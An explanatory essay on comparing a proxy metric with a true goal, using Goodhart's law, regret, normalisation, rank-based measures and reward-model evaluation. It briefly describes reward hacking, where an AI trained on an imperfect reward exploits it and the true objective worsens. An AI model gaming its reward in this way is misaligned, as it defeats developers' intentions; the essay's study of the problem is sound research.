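# Measuring how similar two metrics on world states are, and what that says about optimising a proxy

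## Goals, proxies and what a measure of similarity should do

People often care about something they cannot measure well, so they measure something related, called a proxy, and try to raise that instead. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives examples such as counting steps for health, looking at test scores for education and tracking GDP for welfare. AI developers also depend on proxies, because nobody can write down everything they want from a system. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers train large models on a proxy reward built from human annotations, labels from other AI models or programs that check the output.

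Most goals have several possible proxies. Someone who wants to be healthier might aim for a high daily step count or for long nights of sleep. Researchers have proposed formal ways to judge which proxy is closer to the goal, mostly for the reward functions used to train AI. These proposals share a small vocabulary, and five imaginary weekly routines are enough to introduce most of it.

| Routine | Health (0 to 10) | Steps per day (thousands) | Sleep per night (hours) |
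|---|---|---|---|
| Sits all day, sleeps badly | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Sits most of the day, sleeps long | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Walks to work | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Walks to work and in the evening | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Walks all day on an injured knee | 1 | 30 | 6.5 |

### Metrics, regret and optimisation pressure

A metric here is a function that gives each state of the world a number. In the table, the states are the routines, and each column of numbers is a metric. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the word this way, for a score on states that someone relies on to make decisions. This differs from the mathematical meaning, a distance between two points. The true goal, V, is the metric we want to be high (health), and the proxy, U, is the metric we optimise in its place.

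Regret is the true-goal value lost by optimising the proxy instead of the goal. The best routine for health scores 9. The routine with the most steps scores 1 on health, so the regret of the step count is 8. The routine with the most sleep scores 5, so the regret of sleep is 4. Neth calls this quantity "ideal proxy loss" and also defines an "actual proxy loss", which compares the result with the starting point. A person who already walks to work (health 7) and then maximises sleep loses 2 points, while a person who starts from the first routine (health 2) and does the same gains 3.

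Sleep is the better proxy by regret, even though the step count, unlike sleep, puts the first four routines in the same order as health does. If we remove the injured knee from the list, the step count becomes the better proxy, with a regret of zero, while sleep still has a regret of 4. This one unusual state changes the result because it is where the step count is highest.

How much that state matters also depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores. Manheim and Garrabrant model pressure as a threshold, where only states with a proxy score of at least *c* are allowed. If the person picks at random among all five routines, average health is 4.8. With a threshold of 8,000 steps, it rises to about 5.7. At 12,000 steps it falls to 5, and at 30,000 only the state with the injured knee is left.

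Another way to set the pressure is best-of-*n* sampling, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes. It draws *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Drawing two routines at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with more steps gives an average health of 4.96. Drawing three gives 4.51. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the pressure continuously. In one of its two versions, a program earns a bonus for acting at random, and the pressure rises as the bonus shrinks.

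### Goodhart's law

The rise and fall in those numbers is an instance of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern in the data is likely to break down once policymakers use it to steer the economy. The law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Karwowski and colleagues describe how this happens when a program is trained on an imperfect reward. At first, optimising the proxy also improves the true objective, but past some point the correlation between them breaks down and more optimisation makes the true objective worse. They compare this to exam results, which normally reflect what a student knows until the incentive to score well is strong enough to make cheating worthwhile.

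Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, so the top scorer is usually less good than its score suggests.
- Extremal: selection reaches states unlike the ordinary ones, where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as with the injured knee.
- Causal: someone changes the proxy by a route that breaks its link to the goal, for instance by fastening the step counter to a dog.
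- Adversarial: another party with different goals breaks the link, as when an insurer gives discounts for steps and its customers shake their phones.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, objects to this division because "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, since noise alone does not necessarily make the true goal fall. Whether it falls depends on how heavy-tailed the error is, a result that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews.

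If states are described in enough detail, "counter on the dog" is one more state with a high U and a low V, and a comparison of the two metrics can treat it like any other. Such states hardly ever occur in data collected before anyone was optimising, so a comparison that weights states by how often they occurred will almost ignore them.

### Why raw scores are not comparable

The numbers in a metric are partly arbitrary, so subtracting one metric from another and looking at the size of the differences does not show how similar they are. Choices under risk help show which part of the numbers is meaningful. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The three possible outcomes are wet, dry but encumbered, and dry and free.

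| | Wet | Dry, encumbered | Dry, free | Expected score with umbrella | Expected score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First metric | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Second metric | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

Both metrics rank the outcomes in the same order, but they space them differently, so a walker who maximises the expected score takes the umbrella under the first and leaves it at home under the second. Taking the umbrella guarantees the middle outcome, which scores halfway between the worst and the best in the first metric and a third of the way up in the second. Leaving it at home gives a 40% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so its expected score is 40% of the way up in both metrics. This is lower than the middle outcome's score in the first metric and higher in the second.

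So the order of the scores matters, and so does the relative size of the gaps between them. Nothing else does. Multiply a metric by a positive number *a* and add a constant *b*, and the expected score of every gamble changes in the same way:

E[*a*V + *b*] = *a*E[V] + *b*

Doubling every score, or adding 5 to each, does not change behaviour, because whichever gamble ranked highest before still ranks highest. Changes of this kind are called positive affine transformations. *Utility function* illustrates this with flavours of ice cream.

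Plain subtraction therefore fails as a measure of similarity. Scoring health out of 100 instead of 10 moves the best routine from 9 to 90, a difference of 81 points between two metrics that express identical preferences. Worse, subtraction can make opposite preferences look similar. If health is multiplied by 0.001 in one metric and by −0.001 in another, the two never differ by more than 0.018, but maximising the first gives the healthiest routine and maximising the second gives the injured knee. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, raise both objections against the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. *All I know is Goodhart* therefore uses separate notation for a particular function and for the whole class of functions that express the same preferences.

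Regret also has units, and the usual way to remove them is to divide it by the range of the true goal. In the table, health runs from 1 to 9, a range of 8. The step count then has a regret of 1, the worst possible value, and sleep has a regret of 0.5.

### Goals for behaviour over time

Most of the formal work comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A reward function scores a single step by giving a number to each combination of a state, an action and the next state. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. The return of one run of behaviour is the sum of its discounted rewards, where a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t* and γ is usually a little below 1. The value of a policy is its average return.

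In a simple example, a person starts each day either rested or tired and can walk or stay in. Walking leaves them tired the next morning, and staying in leaves them rested. They start the first day rested, and the discount factor γ is ½ to keep the arithmetic simple. The true reward is 3 for walking when rested, −1 for walking when tired and 0 for staying in. The proxy reward is 1 for every walk and 0 for staying in.

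Someone who always walks is rested on the first day, which counts as 1, and tired on all later days, which together count as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Someone who walks only when rested walks on every odd-numbered day, and these days add up to 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3. They are tired and at home on the days in between, which add up to 2/3.

| State and action | True reward | Proxy reward | Frequency, always walks | Frequency, walks only when rested |
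|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, walk | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rested, stay in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tired, walk | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tired, stay in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Each of the last two columns is an occupancy measure: the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state. As Karwowski and colleagues note, the value of a policy is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies:

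J(π) = Σ η(*s*, *a*) · R(*s*, *a*)

Here π is the policy, η its occupancy measure and R the reward function. Always walking has a true value of 3 − 1 = 2. Walking only when rested has a true value of 3 × 4/3 = 4, the highest any policy can reach. The proxy reverses this order, with a value of 2 for always walking and 4/3 for walking only when rested. Optimising the proxy therefore loses 2 in true value, on a range that runs from 0 for staying in for ever to 4.

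A policy's value is an expected score in all but name. The one difference is that the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 2, instead of 1. The argument about gambles carries over: rescaling a reward function or adding a constant to it changes no preference between policies. (Rewards over time also permit a further harmless change, potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps.)

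The table also shows how a proxy can agree with the true reward on the behaviour someone checks and still fail when optimised. If someone compares the two reward functions using only the behaviour of the person who rests when tired, they see two kinds of day. On both, the true reward is exactly three times the proxy reward, so the agreement is perfect. Optimising the proxy then shifts behaviour towards walking while tired, which the comparison did not cover, and half the attainable value is lost.

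### Four tests for a measure of similarity

A measure of similarity should ignore differences that change no choice, so two metrics that differ only by a positive affine transformation should be at distance zero. How many choices have to match is less obvious. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a program that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both choose A when it is available, but if A becomes unreachable, the program chooses C, the user's least favourite. Agreement on the best option in one setting is therefore too weak a standard if circumstances may change.

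The measure should also be a pseudometric, meaning a distance that is zero between any object and itself, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality (the distance from *x* to *z* is never more than the distance from *x* to *y* plus the distance from *y* to *z*). Unlike an ordinary distance, it may be zero between two different objects, which the first test requires. Gleave and colleagues point out that the triangle inequality is useful when the true reward takes a lot of work to evaluate. One can do that work once to get a stand-in known to lie within a small distance ε of the true reward. Any other reward function is then at most ε further from the true reward than it is from the stand-in.

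Regret fails this test. In the table of routines, maximising sleep leaves health below its maximum by half its range, while maximising health leaves sleep only one hour below its maximum, out of a three-hour range.

A measure of similarity should also be practical to compute. The obvious method is to train a policy on the proxy and see how it does on the true goal. But training takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may be due to the training rather than the proxy. A good result applies only to the environment used in the trial, so it would miss the problem with A, B and C. Checking the proxy against a fixed set of test cases takes less computation, but Skalse and colleagues object that this guarantees accuracy only on cases like those in the set, and optimisation leads away from them. Any method that compares the proxy directly with the true goal needs some access to that goal, which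 Gleave and colleagues concede is rarely available outside benchmarks. When it isn't available, they suggest comparing several learned reward functions with each other and putting more trust in those that cluster together.

For anyone who means to optimise the proxy, the last test matters most, that a small distance implies small regret. Skalse and colleagues call a distance "sound" if the regret, as a share of the true goal's range, never exceeds a fixed multiple of the distance. The converse is also desirable. Without it, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, two reward functions can be far apart even though swapping one for the other does little harm, so the distance would rule out good proxies. But Gleave and colleagues show that no distance can guarantee the converse in every environment. If the next state is random whatever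 one does, all policies are worth the same and regret is always zero, however different the two reward functions are. Skalse and colleagues get both directions by tying their distances to one particular environment.

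## Comparing rankings and scores when there are finitely many states

The simplest case is a finite list of states that all count equally. Even then, common measures of similarity can give different answers about which of two proxies is closer to the true goal. Each row of this table is a state.

| True goal V | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
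| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Proxy A is right about the best state but puts the other four in reverse order. Proxy B scores four states exactly as V does but gives the worst state the top score. There are four common ways to compare a proxy U with V:

- Pair agreement is the share of pairs of states that U and V put in the same order. The number of pairs in opposite order is Kendall's rank distance, after the statistician Maurice Kendall.
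- The largest gap is the biggest difference |U − V| at any state.
- The average gap is the mean of |U − V| over all states.
- The Pearson correlation ρ is the average product of the two metrics' deviations from their means, divided by both standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1.

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Largest gap | 3 | 5 |
| Average gap | 1.6 | 1 |
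| Pearson correlation | 0 | 0 |

B is closer by pair agreement and average gap, A is closer by largest gap, and the correlation is zero for both. (For A the products of the deviations are −2, 0, 0, −2 and 4, and for B they are −4, 2, 0, 0 and 2.)

Which proxy is more useful depends on optimisation pressure. Suppose someone keeps the states with the highest proxy scores and picks one of them at random. The average true value is then:

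| States kept | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Top 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Top 3 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Top 4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| All 5 | 2 | 2 |

B is better for weeding out low scorers, and A is better for finding a single winner.

The form of the pressure matters as well as its strength. With best-of-*n* sampling, repeats allowed, both proxies give an average of 2 when *n* is two, the same as a random pick. At three draws A gives 2.24 and B gives 1.76, and A stays ahead for every larger *n*. B never leads, because best-of-*n* always gives the top scorer the highest chance of selection. Neither proxy gains anything at two draws because both have zero correlation with V. The gain from best-of-two is proportional to the covariance between V and a state's place in the proxy's ranking, and both proxies have evenly spaced scores, so zero correlation with the scores means zero covariance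 with the ranking. Correlation therefore describes the effect of gentle selection, but in this example it doesn't predict what happens at the top of the ranking.

### Pair agreement in the evaluation of reward models

Developers face this problem when they evaluate reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The states are the possible answers to a prompt, V is human judgement and U is the reward model's score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that current benchmarks focus mostly on "accuracy", the share of pairs of answers that the reward model ranks correctly. This is the same measure as pair agreement.

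Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each one in turn as the true goal, with the other nine as proxies, and optimised a language model against every proxy using both best-of-*n* sampling and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself. The rank correlation between accuracy and their measure of regret was about 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different regret.

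They also varied which pairs of answers the test compared. Accuracy predicted regret best for best-of-*n* when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and for PPO when it compared high-ranking answers with middling ones. They attribute this to PPO optimising more aggressively and so producing answers nearer the top, where the agreement of the two metrics matters more. The result matches the pattern of the five-state example in a realistic setting, although the "true goal" in the experiment was itself a reward model. Using more answers per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same annotation budget.

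*RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward-model benchmark, contains a similar warning. Eight strong reward models, trained from the same base as the language model they guided, scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark. The lowest-scoring one gave the best result after PPO. The PPO results all lay between 59.5 and 60.7, so this order may be partly noise, but a 13-point difference in accuracy had little effect after training.

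One remedy is to report best-of-N accuracy alongside pairwise accuracy, as *RMGAP* (2026) does. This measure counts a prompt as a success only if the preferred answer outscores every alternative. On the five states, A would pass this test and B would fail. But a proxy fails whenever it puts the second-best state on top, even if that state is almost as good as the best.

Pair agreement also ignores how far apart the scores are, which affects training. Suppose a proxy scores the five states 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 1. It puts all ten pairs in the right order, but a program that almost never reaches the best state gets scores that hardly differ, so it learns slowly. Razin and colleagues prove a more general result, a lower bound on the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount. The bound grows as the variance of the proxy's scores over the language model's current answers shrinks.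 If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound rises tenfold. In a simplified model of training, they also show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. In some of their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with a higher variance worked better than training on the true reward.

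*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) ignores the sizes of the gaps and measures error by pairs alone, counting a reversed pair as one error and a tie in only one of the two metrics as half an error. It does so because human comparisons may not reveal any true numerical reward beyond an order. That is right for comparisons between single, certain outcomes, but choices under risk, as in the umbrella example, also depend on the gaps. If the goal is only an order, regret has no size, and we can say only whether the proxy picked the right state.

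### From gaps to regret

Unlike pair agreement, gaps put a limit on regret. Let *s* be the best state by V and *u* the state with the highest proxy score. The regret is V(*s*) − V(*u*), which splits into three parts:

V(*s*) − V(*u*) = [V(*s*) − U(*s*)] + [U(*s*) − U(*u*)] + [U(*u*) − V(*u*)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no state has a higher proxy score than *u*. Each of the other brackets is at most the gap at one state. So the regret is at most the sum of the gaps at *s* and *u*, and if no gap anywhere exceeds *e*:

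regret ≤ 2*e*

Two states are enough to come close to this limit. If V is 0 and 1 on the two states and the proxy is 0.51 and 0.50, the largest gap between V and the proxy is 0.51, and the regret from optimising the proxy is 1.

Now suppose we know only that the average gap is *e*. With N equally weighted states the gaps add up to N*e*, and nothing prevents all of that from sitting at *s* and *u*. The same argument then gives a much weaker limit:

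regret ≤ N*e*

Regret can nearly reach this bound. Take 1,000 states worth 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1.000. The proxy matches these values except for the worst state, which it scores at 1.001. The average gap is 0.001, so the bound is 1. The proxy's top state is worth 0.001 instead of 1.000, so the regret is 0.999, which is the whole range of the goal. Yet the two metrics have a correlation of 0.994 and rank 99.8% of pairs in the same order.

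Proxy B is the same construction with five states. In general, when there are N states with evenly spaced values and the proxy moves the worst state just above the best, the correlation is 1 − 6/(N + 1). That is 0 for five states, 0.994 for 1,000 and 0.999994 for a million, and in each case fully optimising the proxy picks the worst state. A high correlation over many states is therefore very weak evidence about the value of the state the proxy scores highest.

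Weaker optimisation brings the average gap back into use. Suppose we pick at random from the *k* states with the highest proxy scores, and compare this with picking from the *k* states with the highest true values. The argument with three brackets still works if we add up the values over each group, and dividing by *k* gives a loss of at most N*e*/*k*. Writing *q* for the share of states kept, *k*/N:

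loss ≤ *e*/*q*

In the list of 1,000, keeping the top 100 limits the loss to 0.01, and the actual loss is 0.009. Keeping the top ten limits it to 0.1, and the actual loss is 0.099. So a small average gap is a useful guarantee for someone who keeps the better half of a list, and almost worthless for someone who keeps one state in a thousand. (With infinitely many states N*e* gives no limit at all, which is where the choice of weights becomes unavoidable.)

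### Putting both metrics on one scale

Gaps between two metrics' scores mean little unless the metrics share a scale. Subtracting 1 from all of proxy B's scores doesn't change any choice based on them. But it raises B's average gap from 1 to 1.6, the same as A's, so B's apparent lead over A depended on an arbitrary constant.

There are two common ways to remove such constants and units. Normalising by range subtracts the lowest score and divides by the distance from lowest to highest, so that every metric runs from 0 to 1. The 2*e* limit then gives the regret as a share of the goal's range. Normalising by variance subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. After that step, the mean squared gap between two metrics is exactly 2(1 − ρ), so the Pearson correlation is itself a measure of gaps. Skalse and colleagues use the equivalent fact that the "Pearson distance", √((1 − ρ)/2),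 is half the root-mean-square gap between the normalised metrics. (EPIC, the measure that Gleave and colleagues proposed for reward functions, builds on this distance.)

The choice between them can change which proxy looks closer. The table shows four more proxies for the same five states, with V = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The gaps are root-mean-square, which gives large differences more weight than a plain average does. Ties at the top are broken at random.

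| Proxy | Scores | Gap, by range | Gap, by variance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: passes only the best state | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0 |
| D: swaps the best and middle states | 0, 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 2 |
| E: fails only the worst state | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| F: swaps the worst and middle states | 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0 |

Normalising by range makes D look closer than C, while normalising by variance makes C look closer, and C has the lower regret. The two methods also rank E and F in opposite orders, but this time normalising by range makes the proxy with the lower regret look closer. Neither method is reliable, because both treat the top and the bottom of the scale alike. Their results can also differ greatly when there are many states, because the range of a metric over N states can be anywhere from 2 to √(2N) standard deviations (about 45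 for 1,000 states). The range is near that upper limit when a couple of extreme states set it and the rest lie close together.

Philosophers have studied the same choice in order to combine the preferences of several people, or the verdicts of several moral theories, when the units are not comparable. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for variance, on the ground that it most plausibly gives each person or theory an equal say. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, however, describes the search for a principled method as in a certain sense a failure. An argument about fairness between people does not carry over to proxies, where the concern is how much true value the optimiser loses.

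A third option, which *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists as "max-mean", is more informative about that. It sets a metric's mean to 0 and its maximum to 1. When V is scaled this way, a random pick scores 0 on average and the best state scores 1, so a negative score means that optimising the proxy was worse than not optimising at all. Proxy A's top state scores 1 and proxy B's scores −1.

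### Giving the top of the ranking more weight

Since strong optimisation ends up at the top of the proxy's ranking, an obvious repair is to count disagreements there more heavily. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed one such measure, rank-biased overlap, for comparing lists of search results. It looks at the first *d* places of both rankings for every depth *d*, and takes the share of items that appear in both. Call this share A*d*. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the formula, which amounts to:

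RBO = (1 − *p*) × (A₁ + *p*A₂ + *p*²A₃ + …)

The parameter *p* lies between 0 and 1, and a small *p* puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. Identical rankings score 1 and rankings with nothing in common score 0.

The overlaps with V at depths one to five are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4 and 1 for proxy A, and 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1 for proxy B. If we count everything beyond the end of the list as agreement, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.32 at *p* = 0.5, and A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.81 at *p* = 0.9. A scores higher in both cases, which corrects the comparison by pair agreement for someone who will take the top state.

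It overcorrects for anyone who optimises less. The difference between the two scores is (1 − *p*)(1 − *p*²/3), which is positive for every *p* below 1. A therefore always comes out closer, although B gives better results when we pick from the top three or four. This example shows that we cannot use *p* to represent optimisation pressure, with a high *p* for weak pressure.

If neither ranking has ties, a rank-biased overlap above *p* guarantees that both metrics have the same top state, so the regret of full optimisation is zero. This is because first place carries a weight of 1 − *p*, and rankings that differ there can score at most *p*. Coarse proxies such as C and E need more care because they have ties. Corsi and Urbano distinguish between tied items that really share a rank and tied items whose order is unknown, and for the second kind they average over all possible orders. That average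 suits an optimiser that breaks ties at random.

In *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, the economists Nishimura and Ok (2022) use the theory of choice to reach a similar repair. They start from the standard distance between preference orderings, which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proposed and which is twice the number of reversed pairs. They object that it ignores where in the ordering a reversal occurs. With five options, for example, the distance is 2 whether the top two or the bottom two are swapped. But a person's choices depend on the "menu", the set of options available. Swapping the top two changes the choice from all eight menus that contain both, whereas swapping the bottom two changes it only from the menu containing just those two.

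Nishimura and Ok's "top-difference" measure counts, for every possible menu, the options that are best under one ordering but not the other, and adds up the counts. For rankings without ties, each menu where the choices differ adds 2. The two swaps have distances of 16 and 2. Nishimura and Ok prove that four axioms single out this measure, and they give a formula that avoids listing all the menus, whose number doubles with each added option.

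Five states have 26 menus of two or more. Proxy A leads to the wrong choice in the 11 menus that lack the best state, and Proxy B in the 15 that contain the worst state. A is therefore closer (a distance of 22 against 30), which is again the opposite of the result from pair agreement. Counting menus also covers the case that worried Gleave and colleagues, where the best option becomes unreachable. However, it assumes that all menus matter equally. A menu drawn at random includes each state with a probability of one half, so the best state is available half the time, and the chance that none of the top ten is available is about one in a thousand. On a long list, this measure therefore hardly depends on the order of the states below the first ten places.

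Top-weighted measures also don't capture the size of the loss. The next table uses the same 1,000 states to compare the proxy that moves the worst state to the top with one that only swaps the best two.

| | Worst state moved to the top | Best two states swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 99.8% | 99.9998% |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Menus with the same choice | 50% | 75% |
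| Regret | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Both top-weighted measures show the problem with the first proxy much more clearly than pair agreement does. But they also penalise the second proxy, which is harmless, and they can't show that one regret is 999 times the other because they use only the order of the states. Suppose the best state is still worth 1 but the other 999 are all worth less than 0.001, in the same order as before. Swapping the best two states would then lose almost all the value, but every figure in the table except the regret would stay the same.

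## Infinitely many states and the choice of weights

Pair agreement and average gaps both depend on counting. Realistic descriptions of the world usually have infinitely many states, because a temperature can take any value in a range and a text can have any length. Counting then no longer shows which of two proxies is closer to the goal.

Suppose we number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on. Proxy 2 gives the wrong score to every multiple of 2 and the right score to all other states. Proxy 3 does the same with the multiples of 3. Counting the errors gives a tie, because we can pair 2 with 3, 4 with 6, 6 with 9 and so on, which matches each error of one proxy with exactly one error of the other.

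An obvious next step is to take the share of errors among the first *n* states and let *n* grow. Mathematicians call this limiting share the natural density of a set. It is 1/2 for Proxy 2 and 1/3 for Proxy 3, so Proxy 3 looks closer. But the result depends on the order of the list. Here are the same states in blocks of ten:

| Block | Eight odd multiples of 3 | One even number | One other odd number |
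|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 9, 15, 21, 27, 33, 39, 45 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 51, 57, 63, 69, 75, 81, 87, 93 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 99, 105, 111, 117, 123, 129, 135, 141 | 6 | 7 |

Every state still appears exactly once, since none of the three kinds ever runs out. Proxy 2 is now wrong once per block, a rate of 1/10. Proxy 3 is wrong eight times per block, and once more in every third block, where the even number is a multiple of 6. That makes 25 errors in every 30 states, a rate of 5/6, so Proxy 2 now looks much closer. Unlike whole numbers, states of the world have no usual order.

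### Why the whole numbers have no uniform probability

With a finite list, counting all states equally means giving each one a probability of 1/N. Norton (2017), in *How to build an infinite lottery machine*, proves that this fails for an infinite list. The probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to infinity if every state has the same positive probability, and to zero if every state has probability zero.

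The proof adds up infinitely many probabilities, which standard probability theory permits under an axiom called countable additivity. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti suggested allowing only finite sums. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, defend this by comparison with the points between 0 and 1. Each point has probability zero, yet the lower half of the interval has probability 1/2. This is possible because the interval contains more points than the axiom lets us add up. If we can add only finitely many terms, each whole number can also have probability zero while some infinite sets of whole numbers have positive probability.

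The drawback is that some sets no longer have a definite probability. For example, numbers whose first digit is 1 make up 1/9 of the numbers up to 99, 56% of those up to 199 and 1/9 of those up to 999. The share never converges, and different "uniform" probabilities give the set different values. Kerkvliet and Meester add a stronger condition that determines the probability of many such sets (about 0.30 for this one), though not all.

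"Uniform" itself has several meanings here. *On the probability that two random integers are coprime* (2018) lists three that mathematicians have studied:

- The probability of a set equals its natural density wherever that exists.
- Adding 1 to every number in a set leaves its probability unchanged.
- All remainders after division by *k* are equally likely, for every *k*.

All three give error rates of 1/2 and 1/3 for the two proxies, but they also use the usual order of the numbers. The fair lottery in *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) uses that order too. It gives each ticket an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any ordinary positive number, and matches the limiting shares.

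Norton argues that a truly even-handed choice must satisfy "label independence", meaning the chances stay the same however we shuffle the labels. This rules out even de Finetti's version. One shuffle turns the even numbers into the multiples of 4, and another turns them into the remaining even numbers (2, 6, 10, ...). All three sets must then have the same probability. The last two together make up the first, so that probability is zero. The odd numbers have probability zero for the same reason, so the total is again zero instead of 1.

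Pruss (2022) describes a proposal by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen that does respect shuffling. Every finite set of tickets has probability zero, every set that leaves out only finitely many tickets has probability one, and no other set has a probability at all. The sets of errors for Proxy 2 and Proxy 3 are both of this last kind, so we can't use this approach to determine which proxy is closer.

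### Coordinates and curves

A uniform probability does exist on a continuum, but it depends on which quantity we use to describe the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If side length is uniform, half the cubes have sides under half a foot. Cubes that small have faces under a quarter of a square foot, so if face area is uniform instead, they make up only a quarter of the total.

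The choice of weights can reverse a comparison of proxies. Suppose Proxy S misjudges cubes with sides under 0.5 feet and Proxy L misjudges cubes with sides over 0.6 feet.

| Uniform in | Error rate of Proxy S | Error rate of Proxy L |
|---|---|---|
| Side length, *x* | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Face area, *x*² | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Volume, *x*³ | 0.125 | 0.784 |

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to defend uniform probabilities by requiring the same answer for every equivalent statement of a problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this requirement sometimes leaves exactly one possible distribution. It works only if we already know which statements are equivalent, and for states of the world, deciding this is as hard as choosing the coordinate.

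A state can also be a whole curve, such as the temperature of a room at every moment of a day, which takes infinitely many numbers to describe. Spaces of such curves have no counterpart of ordinary volume. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, in *Prevalence*, give a short proof for a large class of these spaces, assuming that moving a region does not change its volume. Suppose some ball has finite volume. Because there are infinitely many directions, infinitely many separate balls of a quarter of its radius fit inside it. These have equal volumes and a finite total, so each has volume zero. A sequence of balls of this smaller size covers the whole space, so the space has volume zero too. Otherwise, every ball, however small, has infinite volume.

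We also cannot meet the weaker requirement that a region of volume zero still has volume zero after it is moved, unless we allow measures that cannot be built up from pieces of finite size. Hunt and colleagues therefore define "almost everywhere" without relying on any single measure of volume. We could use their definition to show that a proxy's errors are negligible, but not to distinguish an error rate of 1/2 from one of 1/3.

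### Weights and the states they neglect

The solution is to weight each state by how much it should count. The weights are positive numbers that add up to 1 or, on a continuum, a density that integrates to 1. A proxy's error rate is then the total weight of the states where it is wrong, and the average gap and the correlation become weighted averages.

Weighting the states gives a definite answer, but that answer can depend on the weights chosen. The table shows two weightings of the numbered states that differ only in the weights of states 2 and 3.

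| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Later states | Error rate of Proxy 2 | Error rate of Proxy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving weights | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | halve each time | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| States 2 and 3 swapped | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 | halve each time | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Any weights on an infinite list of states must be concentrated on a small part of it. If we add them up in order, the total passes 0.99 after finitely many states, and the infinitely many remaining states together have less than 1% of the weight. In a physical example that Norton discusses, someone tosses a coin for each binary digit of a number, and after each toss uses a second coin to decide whether to stop. Any whole number could come up, but 99.9% of the time it has ten binary digits or fewer.

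The main difficulty with weights is that the average gap can be as small as we like while the regret stays large. Let the true goal V be 1 on odd states and 0 on even states, with halving weights. Let the proxy U equal V everywhere except at a single even state *m*, where U is 2. Optimising U selects state *m*, so the regret is 1, the full range of the goal, whatever *m* is. The average gap is 2 × 2^−*m*, which is about 0.002 if *m* is 10 and two in a million if *m* is 20.

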